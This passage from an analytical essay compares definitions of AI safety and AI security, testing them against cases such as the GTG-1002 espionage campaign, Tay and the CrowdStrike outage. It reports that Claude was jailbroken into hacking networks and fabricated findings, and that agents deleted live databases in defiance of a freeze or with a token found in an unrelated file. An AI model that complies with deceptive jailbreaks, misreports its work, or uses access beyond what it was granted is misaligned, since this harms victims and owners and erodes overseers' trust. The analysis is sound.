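The British government's first definitions have the same gap. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out plans for a state body to test advanced AI, defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating "harms from AI", whether "deliberate or accidental". This follows the split by direction, since it covers all outward harm regardless of intent. But the paper defines AI security as protecting AI models and systems from "attacks by malicious actors", which depends on intent. Accidental damage to a model, such as a contractor spilling coffee on the computers that hold it, falls under neither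 definition.

Security seems to be the more settled of the two words in AI. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports that experts agree it means protecting models from external threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data, but use "safety" more loosely. They may agree partly because these examples are all attacks. The examples don't show whether the same experts would count the coffee case as a security problem.

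A definition can also follow the direction of harm in summary but go beyond it in full. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), written for companies that use AI, summarises security as protecting AI systems from threats and safety as keeping the systems' behaviour in line with human values and ethics. Its full definition of security, however, also covers "unauthorized use" and the accountability of AI systems, meaning that people should be able to see, audit and control what AI agents do with the permissions they receive. Under that definition, a control on an agent's permissions would be a security measure even if the harm it prevents is to somebody outside the system, such as a customer whose account the agent would otherwise empty without permission.

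In February 2025 the British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit fraud. The government connected the change with protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime. Under the 2023 definitions, these misuses were all safety matters, because they involve people deliberately using AI to harm the outside world. The institute had also listed tests for such dangers among its first priorities in 2023, so the new name doesn't reflect a newly discovered risk. "Security" now meant the security of the country and its citizens rather than that of the AI system.

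### Moving the boundary

As the corrupted map server showed, the split by direction depends on where we draw the boundary. AI products often have several layers, so the boundary can go in more than two places. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an assistant that uses another company's language model. A bug in the bank's own software drops the decimal point, so the model receives an interest rate of 45% instead of 4.5%. A loan officer follows the assistant's advice, and the bank loses money.

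If the boundary encloses only the model, the wrong figure enters from outside and spoils the model's work, which is a security matter. The model's bad advice then harms the bank, which is a safety matter. If the boundary encloses the whole application, including the bank's software, a bug inside the boundary causes a loss outside it, so the event is only a safety matter. If it encloses the whole bank, including its staff and money, the harm starts and ends inside, and the rule doesn't classify it. Dividing by intent makes the event a safety matter wherever the boundary is drawn, because nobody intended the loss.

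Each of these boundaries is reasonable. A company that sells models naturally thinks about the model, and a bank regulator naturally thinks about the bank. The UK government defined an "AI system" as the complete hardware and software through which people develop, deploy or provide models. For the bank's assistant, this could include both the model company's training computers and the bank's own machines, even if the two firms have never seen each other's equipment.

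Letting each organisation draw the boundary around whatever it controls would make the rule more definite. The model company would then treat the problem as a bad input from outside, and could teach the model to question an absurd interest rate. The bank would treat it as a bug in its own software, and could fix it. Karanikas calls a precise definition of the system vitally important for deciding what counts as its environment, and this practice would at least provide one. But the two organisations would still disagree about the label if they had to file a joint report.

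### Insiders, and accidents that start outside

In October 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot and killed her while she was India's prime minister. Karanikas uses the case to show that an attack can come from within a system. If the system includes both the prime minister and the people who protected her, the harm never crossed its boundary, so under the split by direction it is neither a safety failure nor a security failure. Yet it would be strange to deny that her security failed. Drawing the boundary around the prime minister alone would make the attack inward, but it would also make all her guards, even the loyal ones, part of her environment, and the boundary would no longer describe the protection that failed. Under the split by intent, the killing is a security failure because the bodyguards meant to kill her.

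The same problem arises when an engineer at an AI company copies and sells a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The British definition of an AI system includes only hardware and software, so the engineer counts as part of the environment and the harm runs inward. This works for theft, but it is less natural when people are part of how the system runs, such as bodyguards or staff who approve an AI system's decisions. The boundary may also depend on whose interests are at stake. Qi and colleagues observe that the company providing an AI service may itself be the adversary, since it can read its customers' conversations. The company is an insider if the boundary includes its servers, but an outsider if the customer draws the boundary around his own computer.

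Accidents can also start outside the system. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The water disabled the emergency power supply, the reactors lost their cooling, and radioactive material escaped. Karanikas treats this as a safety event that began in the environment, which is a problem for the view that safety concerns only harm that starts in the system. Under the split by direction, the tsunami's damage to the plant would be a security matter and the release of radiation a safety matter. A sea wall would then be a security measure, which is consistent, but most nuclear engineers would find it strange.

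Fukushima resembles the hacked car, in that the harm crosses the boundary twice. There are at least three ways to label such an event:

- **By the first crossing.** The hacked car is a security matter, but so is Fukushima.
- **By the last crossing.** Both are safety matters, and so is nearly every other attack in which somebody outside gets hurt. "Security" is left with attacks whose harm stops at the system, such as thefts and outages.
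- **By each crossing separately.** Both events are a security matter followed by a safety matter.

Qi and colleagues label each crossing separately, which is probably the best choice for design because different measures work at each crossing. A sea wall keeps water out of a nuclear plant, and a containment building keeps radiation in. Separate labels can also be applied before the outcome is known. Qi and colleagues stress that a compromised system needn't harm anybody, so an engineer who labelled by the last crossing couldn't label a break-in until it was over. The disadvantage of separate labels is that an event no longer has one label overall, which makes it harder to decide which office should handle it.

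The order can also be reversed. Karanikas gives the example of a faulty component that causes a fire, which damages a building's surveillance cameras and leaves it open to intruders. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* mentions that a safety mechanism can itself create an opening for attackers. For example, a carmaker might install a remote stop command to protect pedestrians from a malfunctioning car, and a hacker could use the command to halt every car in a city. Harm can also go both ways at once. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses *prompt injection*, slipping instructions into the text that an AI system reads, to get harmful content past its filters and out into the world while also extracting the company's confidential training data.

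### The SEMA framework

Each rule leaves something out, so one option is to use both. In *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009), Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet introduced a framework that does this, to capture what they called the "moving perimeters" of the two ideas. They published it in full in 2010 as SEMA, which stands for System-Environment and Malicious-Accidental. It is meant to show what people already mean by "safety" and "security", so it doesn't settle which usage is correct. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet wanted engineers who work together on critical infrastructure to discover differences in usage before a misunderstanding got into a system's design or left a risk with nobody in charge of it.

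Slides by Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès (2015), *Dynamic graphical models for security and safety joint modeling*, combine the two rules in a compact table of six cells. The columns separate malicious from accidental risks, and the rows cover harm from the environment to the system, from the system to the environment, and from the system to itself. There is an example for each cell in the case of a hydroelectric dam, if its staff are counted as part of the system.

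| | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment harms system** | Hackers damage the control computers. Security under both splits. | A landslide cracks the wall. Safety by intent, security by direction. |
| **System harms environment** | An operator opens the gates to flood a village. Security by intent, safety by direction. | A gate jams open and floods a village. Safety under both splits. |
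| **System harms itself** | A technician sabotages a turbine. Security by intent, no label by direction. | A worn bearing wrecks a turbine. Safety by intent, no label by direction. |

The bottom row partly addresses Karanikas's criticism that SEMA overlooks malicious people within a system. He summarises the framework using only the two cells in which both splits agree, with malicious harm from the environment to the system as security and accidental harm from the system to the environment as safety. His objection holds against anyone who takes these two cells as complete definitions. Among all six cells, Gandhi's bodyguards belong in the bottom left. Fukushima needs two cells, one for the tsunami's damage to the plant and one for the release of radiation, because each cell describes a single step in a chain of events.

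Ordinary usage in the three sectors that Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet compared, the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications, shows how inconsistencies arise. In nuclear power, the IAEA's definition of security covers malicious acts whichever way the harm goes, so it fills the whole left column. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security* (English edition 2009), from the French institute IRSN, has a section entitled "Similar risks but different causes" and another about the common purpose of protecting people and the environment. If safety and security staff are both trying to keep radiation away from the public, the direction of harm can't distinguish them.

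Electrical engineers, by contrast, call a power grid secure if it can withstand a sudden disturbance, such as the loss of any one line or generator, whether a saboteur or a storm caused it. Their use of "security" is therefore close to the split by direction of harm. Kriaa (2016), in her thesis on industrial control systems, remarks that "safety" and "security" mean different things to electrical engineers and to the nuclear community. If wind brings down the lines that supply a nuclear plant, for example, the grid operator has a security problem and the plant has a safety problem, each in its own field's sense of the word.

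Telecommunications is less clear-cut. Network engineers usually explain security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Qi and colleagues define a system as available if authorised people can access and use it on demand, without mentioning an attacker. A digger that cuts a cable takes away availability just as a hacker can. But much of the work on network security assumes an adversary, so a network engineer might use "security" with or without an attacker in mind.

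Bouissou and colleagues also say that safety and security can conflict, reinforce each other, depend on each other, or be independent. The carmaker's remote stop command is an example of conflict. A log of every command a car receives reinforces both, because it helps engineers find faults and intruders. A speed limiter shows dependence, since it protects pedestrians only if attackers can't switch it off. These relations are a reason to analyse both kinds of risk together, whatever they are called.

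### The four main cells for AI

Without the bottom row, SEMA has four cells, which are enough to show where the two splits disagree about AI.

| | The AI system harms the world | The world harms the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | *The splits disagree.* A fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails. Security by intent, safety by direction. | *The splits agree on security.* A spy steals a model's weights. |
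| **Accidental** | *The splits agree on safety.* A medical model misses a tumour. | *The splits disagree.* Web pages full of innocent mistakes get into the training data and make a model worse. Safety by intent, security by direction. |

Someone who thinks of safety as preventing malfunctions and security as keeping out hackers never has to choose between the two splits, because the splits agree on both. They disagree only on misuse (top left) and accidental damage to the system (bottom right).

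Writers who combine the two rules make different choices about these cells. In her thesis, Kriaa uses both intent and the direction of harm to define safety, which she ties to accidental risks that originate in the system and affect its environment. She uses only intent to define security, which she ties to malicious risks of any kind. The next table compares her definitions with those of Qi and colleagues and the British definitions of 2023 across all six cells of SEMA.

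| Harm | Qi and colleagues | UK government | Kriaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider attacks the system | Security | Security | Security |
| Outside accident damages the system | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Someone uses the system to harm others | Safety | Safety | Security |
| System harms others by accident | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Insider attacks the system | Neither | Security | Security |
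| One part of the system damages another by accident | Neither | Neither | Neither |

All three pairs of definitions leave accidental damage to the system without a label, wherever the accident starts. This may not be an oversight, since many companies would call such damage a matter of reliability or maintenance and already have staff for it. The gap becomes a problem if someone assumes that "safety and security" together cover everything that can go wrong. For example, a company that checked its plans only against these definitions could miss the need to keep a spare copy of its model in case of fire.

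Qi and colleagues worry about a similar gap between academics and policymakers. Academics might ask for "AI safety" regulations and tacitly include protection against attacks, while the policymakers who write the rules use the narrower meaning they know from other industries. The rules would then omit protection against attacks without anyone having decided to leave it out. As evidence that "safety" can displace "security", Qi and colleagues counted words in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language models and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of which concerned attacks on AI. This is weak evidence on its own, since a report can discuss attacks under other names. But they also judge that reports of this kind seldom treat such vulnerabilities systematically.

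The simplest way to avoid these gaps is to name the cell instead of choosing between "safety" and "security". An engineer could describe a stolen model as malicious inward harm and a missed tumour as accidental outward harm, and nobody would need to agree on what "safety" means. But these descriptions are clumsy, and a company couldn't tell from them which of its two departments should act. They also still require a boundary to define "inward" and "outward".

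Combining the two rules is most useful for chains of events, where a single label loses information. The hacked car involves malicious harm in both directions if the hacker wanted the crash, and Fukushima involved accidental harm in both. In the case of the software thief who caused a crash by mistake, malicious inward harm led to accidental outward harm. Either better protection against theft or a check that stops a car from starting with a damaged file would have prevented that crash.

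## How each rule classifies misuse

Misuse is one of the two cells that the two rules classify differently. The fraudster with his scam emails is a simple example. In a larger case from 2025, the misuse had several steps and the victims had computer systems of their own.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic, an American AI company, detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers were breaking into other organisations using Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's language model, Claude, write and run software with little supervision. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

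People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the rest. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the copied data by its value to a spy. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90%. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. These figures come from Anthropic, whose product the group used and which could see only what passed through Claude. Its shorter online summary first credited Claude with thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second.

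Under the rule based on intent, the whole campaign is a security matter because the operators meant to break in and steal. Software did most of the work, but that doesn't change the classification, because the operators wanted the result.

Dividing safety from security by the direction of harm first requires a boundary. The two obvious choices are one that encloses Claude and the software Anthropic runs around it, and one that encloses a victim's network.

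| Step | Boundary around Anthropic's system | Boundary around a victim's network |
|---|---|---|
| The operators get Claude past its guardrails | Security, if the guardrails are part of the system | Nothing has happened yet |
| Claude breaks into the network | Safety | Security |
| Claude copies the data for the operators | Safety | Security |

So the same break-in is a safety matter for Anthropic and a security breach for, say, a bank. Both labels can be right because the two organisations have different work to do. The bank has to close the weakness and change its passwords. Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days, warned the organisations affected and improved the programs that flag suspicious use of Claude. If the spies later used the copied passwords to rob the bank's customers, the bank would also have a safety matter, because the harm would have passed through its network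 to people outside.

The split by intent calls everything "security", which might send the case to the wrong people. A company's security staff usually guard its own computers, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group broke into those. Anthropic gave the investigation to a separate team that handles misuse. The company avoids choosing between the two terms, writing of "safety and security measures" against misuse and adding what it had learned to its "safety and security controls". In September 2026 it was still using the neutral word "misuse", in the title of its threat report *Countering misuse of AI*.

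Neither label comfortably fits Claude's unreliable reports during the campaign. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check everything. Nobody seems to have intended this defect, so by intent it would be a safety matter. It would also be one by direction of harm, because the spies were the ones harmed. Fixing it would then count as a safety improvement, even though it would have made Claude a better tool for espionage.

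### Whether a guardrail is part of the system

The first row of the table is conditional because it isn't obvious that the world did anything to the system when the operators misled Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, and the operators got round this training by misleading Claude about the purpose of the work, which Anthropic calls jailbreaking. They didn't steal or alter the model's weights, and other customers presumably went on using the same Claude.

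One view is that a guardrail is only a means of preventing harm outside the AI system. Suppose a pharmacist refuses to sell a dangerous drug without a good reason, and a customer gets it by lying. Most people would say he deceived the pharmacist and wronged whoever he poisons, but few would say he attacked the pharmacy. If guardrails are like this, GTG-1002 caused harm only outside the system, and the campaign was entirely a safety matter for Anthropic. Critics who dismiss jailbreak research because a chatbot's advice on bombs is useless seem to take this view, since they judge a jailbreak only by the damage that follows.

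Qi and colleagues count a broken guardrail as a security failure in itself because it violates system integrity, which requires that a system perform its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. If the developers intend a model to refuse certain requests, refusing is one of its functions, and a user who manipulates it into complying has impaired that function. Qi and colleagues treat the attacks on guardrails and the defences against them as a "self-contained security game", a kind of abstraction they describe as fundamental to security thinking. Cryptographers similarly test whether a cipher can resist attack without considering what messages people will encrypt with it.

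Their case also rested on a 2024 forecast that jailbroken models would become more dangerous. GTG-1002 is some evidence that they were right, since the group used a jailbroken model in real break-ins the following year. This evidence is limited, because the group relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools. A state-sponsored team could perhaps have done the same work without Claude, though more slowly.

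A good reason to study guardrails as targets isn't quite a reason to classify them as part of the system, though. One way to test the classification is to consider a case with no harm outside the system. Suppose a shop trains its chatbot never to mention a rival's products, and a customer gets it to recommend one. On Qi and colleagues' account the chatbot has lost some integrity, just as Claude did, although nobody is in danger. Someone who calls this a small security failure is already treating the guardrail as part of the system, while someone who thinks nothing worth a label has happened probably valued guardrails for the harm they prevent. I suspect most security specialists would call it a security failure, since they are used to reporting weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

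The word "unauthorised" also limits the argument. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can remove many of the safeguards from such models. A fraudster who does this changes his own copy on his own computer. If the licence lets him, he has manipulated nothing without permission, and it is hard to name a system that he attacked. His emails and his victims are the same as before. His fraud is still a security matter under the split by intent and a safety matter under the split by direction, but there is no longer a separate security failure at the guardrail, because that failure exists only where somebody else has the right to decide what the model will refuse.

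Because refusal training stops only users who give up when the model refuses, Qi and colleagues treat preventing misuse as a safety aim and protecting the refusals as security work. They therefore want testers doing *red-teaming*, which means trying to get harmful output from a model before the public can, to state which sort of user they have in mind. Early red-teaming of language models seldom included the kinds of attack that security researchers study. If a model refuses 99 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, it has done well against a clumsy fraudster, but testers have learned almost nothing about how it would do against a group like GTG-1002.

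Axios reports that experts who take a broad view of safety include jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards) in it, along with deepfakes and biased decisions, though others classify jailbreaks under security.

### Misuse that attacks nothing

Under the split by intent, fraud is a security matter even if the fraudster meets no guardrail, because he means harm. Combining this rule with a definition of security taken from computing, as Lin and colleagues do, causes a problem because their definition covers only attacks on the system's own data, algorithms or operations.

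Suppose the fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill. The chatbot writes one, as it would for any honest business, and he sends it to a thousand people who owe him nothing. The chatbot has leaked no secrets, nobody has tampered with it, and it is still running, so by the definition it was secure. Yet Lin and colleagues also sort the problems of different AI applications in a table, whose security column covers malicious threats and "intentional misuse". For chatbots, the column includes preventing people from deliberately using them to produce disinformation or malicious code.

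The table's safety column for chatbots includes avoiding "inherently harmful instructions", which creates a second difficulty. If a chatbot writes a computer virus for someone who simply asked for it, the failure could go in either column, depending on whether one looks at what the chatbot produced or who wanted it.

One way to remove the tension is to read "operations" very broadly. Lin and colleagues count an AI system's critical functions among the assets worth protecting, so abusing a function might be an attack on it. But then the fraudster's polite request is an attack, and so is any other use that the developer would dislike. Another way is to say that the definition describes a property of a system, while the table describes the work of security specialists, which can include more. This is the charitable reading, and possibly what Lin and colleagues had in mind, since the caption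 to one of their diagrams puts misuse at the intersection of safety and security. The most direct way would be to add misuse to the definition. The definition would then follow intent consistently, but it would no longer match confidentiality, integrity and availability so neatly.

The tension probably arises because Lin and colleagues' definition of security requires both an adversary and an attack on the system, whereas their contrast between safety and security mentions only the adversary. In the four-cell table, the definition covers malicious harm to the system, and the contrast covers both malicious cells. In the GTG-1002 campaign, getting Claude past its guardrails fits their definition of an attack. The break-ins that followed were attacks on the victims' systems, not on Claude, so with respect to Claude they fit only the contrast.

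### People who provoke a chatbot for fun

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from the conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, many of them after users coaxed it, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability. Qi and colleagues instead stress the users' curiosity and amusement, and they cite Tay as an example of the grey area between adversarial and ordinary use.

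The split by direction of harm classifies Tay easily because it doesn't depend on motive. The users who manipulated Tay harmed the system, if its polite behavior was part of what Microsoft was protecting, so that was a security failure. The messages harmed the people who read them, so they were a safety failure. Both classifications hold whether the users were committed racists or bored students.

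Dividing safety from security by intent requires sorting Tay's users by motive. Some presumably wanted to hurt the people Tay insulted, so their part in the episode is a security matter. Others wanted to see whether a large company's chatbot would repeat something disgusting. They intended the message, but perhaps not any injury to its readers. If intent has to concern the harmful outcome, as Karanikas argues, their part is a safety matter, even though they typed the same words as the first group. Because Tay learned from all its users, some of its messages may have had dozens of contributors with different motives.

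For an engineer, a crowd of curious users may be as dangerous as an attacker. A hundred thousand users who each try ten unusual requests make a million tries, as many as the blind attacker in the earlier calculation. If their requests are equally random, they have the same chance of finding a one-in-a-million flaw, about 63%. They will also post the result online, where somebody with worse intentions can copy it. So even a guardrail meant only to withstand curious users has to be fairly strong. After a guardrail fails, though, the students usually lose interest, whereas GTG-1002 went on to use what it had unlocked.

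### How governments and companies sort misuse

Most of the institutions that write about advanced AI put misuse under safety, though the exceptions are important.

| Institution | Usual label for misuse | What "security" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | Safety | Resilience to technical interference (2025 definition) |
| British institute before February 2025 | Safety | Protecting AI systems from attackers |
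| British institute since February 2025 | Security | Protecting the country and its citizens |
| Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safety, usually as "misuse" | Mostly protecting model weights |

The international reports use both splits, at different levels. The 2025 edition had a category for risks from malicious use, such as disinformation and attacks on computers. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society such as lost jobs). Everything the reports cover counts as AI safety, which fits the split by direction, and intent then separates malicious use from malfunctions. This seems sensible, but it doesn't keep attackers entirely out of the malfunctions category, where Bengio and colleagues mention that malicious actors can cause failures by interfering with a model's development or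 feeding it inputs that evade its safeguards. GTG-1002 would therefore appear under malfunctions for its jailbreak and under malicious use for its break-ins.

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, misuse moved from safety to security. Somebody intends each of the dangers the government cited as reasons for the change, so the new name is compatible with the split by intent. But the government also had national security in mind, which is a separate idea. Spying by a foreign state is a national security matter because of who does it and whom they spy on, whichever way the harm crosses an AI system's boundary. A lone fraudster's use of Claude in the same way might not be a national security matter.

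The name changed in the same month that Britain and the United States declined, at a summit in Paris, to sign a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Experts told Axios that treating safety mainly as security could be risky if it left out ethical concerns such as bias. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, warned against rigid definitions and worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. He also doubted that the new names would change much, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective. The old vocabulary is still in use. The renamed institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which uses "safety" for the same dangers that the institute's new name describes as "security".

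AI companies publish documents that describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues call them Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The three best known put the misuse of models at the centre:

- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** marks a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT-Agent this way as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence.
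- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** sets AI Safety Levels, based partly on what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released at Level 3, again because it couldn't rule the danger out.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** sets Critical Capability Levels. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

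In all three cases the concern is what a malicious user could do to other people. Only Google DeepMind's document has "safety" in its title, but Anthropic's levels are also called safety levels. In the frameworks, "security" mostly means protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic's Level 3, for example, combined a security standard against weight theft with a deployment standard against misuse. Google DeepMind made a similar division and also has a category for misalignment. OpenAI's framework also includes "cybersecurity" among the dangerous abilities it tracks, meaning a model's skill at attacking other people's computers.

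This vocabulary is close to the split by direction. If GTG-1002 had stolen Claude's weights, that would have been a security failure in Anthropic's sense. The group only used Claude, so its actions were misuse. But the companies guard the weights partly to prevent misuse, because a thief can run a stolen model without the monitoring that led Anthropic to GTG-1002.

### Whether "safety" has come to cover too much

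Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has broadened as people have applied the word to AI. They borrow the idea of *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who studied how words for harm broaden over time. "Bullying", for instance, originally meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

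Fearnley and Habli measure the change against a common definition from safety engineering, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that in AI the concept has crept horizontally towards systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically towards mild effects on people's moods and mental wellbeing. In 2024, for example, the British institute included biased outputs and effects on democracy among "safety-relevant" matters. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the 2023 summit on AI safety had stretched the concept to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and help people who had lost their jobs.

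Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether broadening the notion of safety is progress. A broad notion encourages companies to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with. But it has also caused quarrels among researchers, and a concept that covers everything stops being useful in practice. They also mention *safetywashing*, in which companies present a general improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in safety. Stopping Claude from inventing passwords could be an example, since it would help honest programmers and spies alike.

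Fearnley and Habli's evidence of creep doesn't concern misuse, though people sometimes treat misuse as part of it. Their starting definition doesn't mention intent, so a poisoning counts as harm to health whether or not somebody planned it. On their account, the harms that count have changed. The dispute over misuse is about whether a deliberate harm belongs with safety or security.

The case of GTG-1002 raises both questions. The spies copied data, which doesn't injure anyone or pollute anything. It isn't clearly property damage either, because Fearnley and Habli describe that as the loss or degradation of things like infrastructure and equipment, and the victims still had their data. Calling the break-ins a safety matter for Anthropic therefore requires a wider idea of harm, as well as dividing safety from security by the direction of harm. If the group had used Claude to wreck the controls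 of one of the chemical manufacturers on its list, the older idea of harm would have been enough.

Neither rule limits how much counts as safety. Dividing by direction includes any harm that a system does to the world, however slight, and dividing by intent includes any harm that nobody intended. Any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a list of the harms that matter for a given purpose. Bengio and colleagues set one in 2026 by restricting their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, and kept malicious use.

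## How each rule classifies defects and accidental damage

Unlike misuse, defects usually don't involve anyone who wants the harm, and in simple cases both rules classify them the same way. Suppose the hospital that uses AI to look for tumours buys new scanners. Their images are slightly brighter than the ones the model learned from, and the model starts to miss small tumours that it used to find. Engineers call this a *distribution shift*, meaning that the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Nobody meant to hurt the patients, and the harm goes outward from the model to them, so this is a safety matter under both rules. Qi and colleagues also list weakness under distribution shift among the usual concerns of safety research.

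Accidents that damage the system itself, or the company that runs it, are harder to classify.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the American company CrowdStrike made computers running Microsoft Windows crash and restart in a loop. The update was for Falcon, software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya repeats an estimate of 8.5 million crashed machines. Falcon includes machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the content that failed as separate from them, so this wasn't really an AI failure. It is still a good test of the two rules because it was an accident that damaged computer systems, and people disagreed in public about whether to call it a security incident.

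Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code that ran it supplied only 20 values. This caused no problems for months because the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches anything. The company's twelve automated test cases also used a wildcard there. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern with a specific criterion in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed. Windows crashed with it because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

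On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, posted that it was "not a security or cyber incident" and, in a separate statement, that it was "not a security incident or cyberattack" (Fortune, 2024). In *To Our Customers and Partners*, he claimed only that a defect had caused the outage and that it was not a cyberattack. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, repeated this explanation in *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), citing CrowdStrike for the absence of "malicious cyber activity".

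The narrower claim is much easier to defend, because availability is one of the three standard security properties and millions of computers had lost it. Kurtz also wrote that customers remained "fully protected", which was true roughly in the sense that the crashed computers were inaccessible to attackers as well as to their users.

Lawyers took up the question within days. DWF's *Did Crowdstrike cause GDPR personal data breaches?* (2024), an article from another law firm, argues that security also includes protection against hazards and accidents. On that view, the affected organisations had suffered a security breach but not an attack. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives this some support by defining a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to "accidental or unlawful" destruction or loss of data, among other things. EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025),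 a leaflet from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, goes further and counts accidental loss of access to personal data as an "availability breach". Italy's authority opened an inquiry into the outage on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2024).

*Crowdstrike and personal data breaches* (2024), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, argues the opposite, that temporarily losing access to data because of the outage was not a personal data breach. It argues that "loss" in the law means that somebody had the data and no longer has it, and a crashed computer still has its data. A LinkedIn poll of about a hundred people, reported in the post, split evenly on the question. DWF replies, in effect, that a hospital without its records for a day may be as badly off as one that has lost them for good. The two sides disagree about the meaning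 of "loss", and neither relies on the absence of an attacker, so European law won't follow the split by intent here whichever side is right.

American guidance uses a third criterion, lawful authority. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a legal definition under which an incident can be anything that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". All the paper's examples involve an attacker, but the definition doesn't require one. An employee who unplugs a server he was told to leave alone acts without authority, whatever his motives. CrowdStrike's customers had installed software that fetched the company's updates, so the faulty file probably arrived with authority. If so, Kurtz was right that the outage was not a security incident, though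 not because it was accidental.

The outage is a safety matter under the split by intent, and Kurtz's statements fit that rule. Under the split by direction, the answer depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the boundary encloses CrowdStrike's software and servers, the outage is a safety matter because the harm went outward, to Windows and the customers. If it encloses a customer's computer with Falcon installed, the outage is a security matter because the harm arrived from outside in an update. So the company could deny a security incident while its customers reported one, and both could be using the split by direction correctly.

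The bug itself might also have counted as a security problem. In August 2024, CrowdStrike responded to claims that attackers could exploit it. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) denies that anyone could have used the bug to run their own code or gain extra privileges on a machine. The company was defending its own product, although it says that others reviewed the analysis. If the critics had been right, the same missing check would have been both a defect that crashed computers by accident and a vulnerability open to intruders. Both rules sort harms by how they happen, so neither gives a single label to a flaw that could cause harm in either way. CrowdStrike could fix the bug without settling on a label, because the check it added on 25 July stops the program reading past the end of the list whether the bad file comes from a careless employee or a saboteur.

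### The deleted database

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have caused similar losses. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing it, although he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune's account relies on Lemkin's social media posts.

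Both the customer and the supplier published accounts of a later case. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, his small company, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on the *staging* copy, which developers use for testing, when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted Crane's data. It searched for an access token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full control over his Railway account. The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, turned out to contain the live database and its backups.

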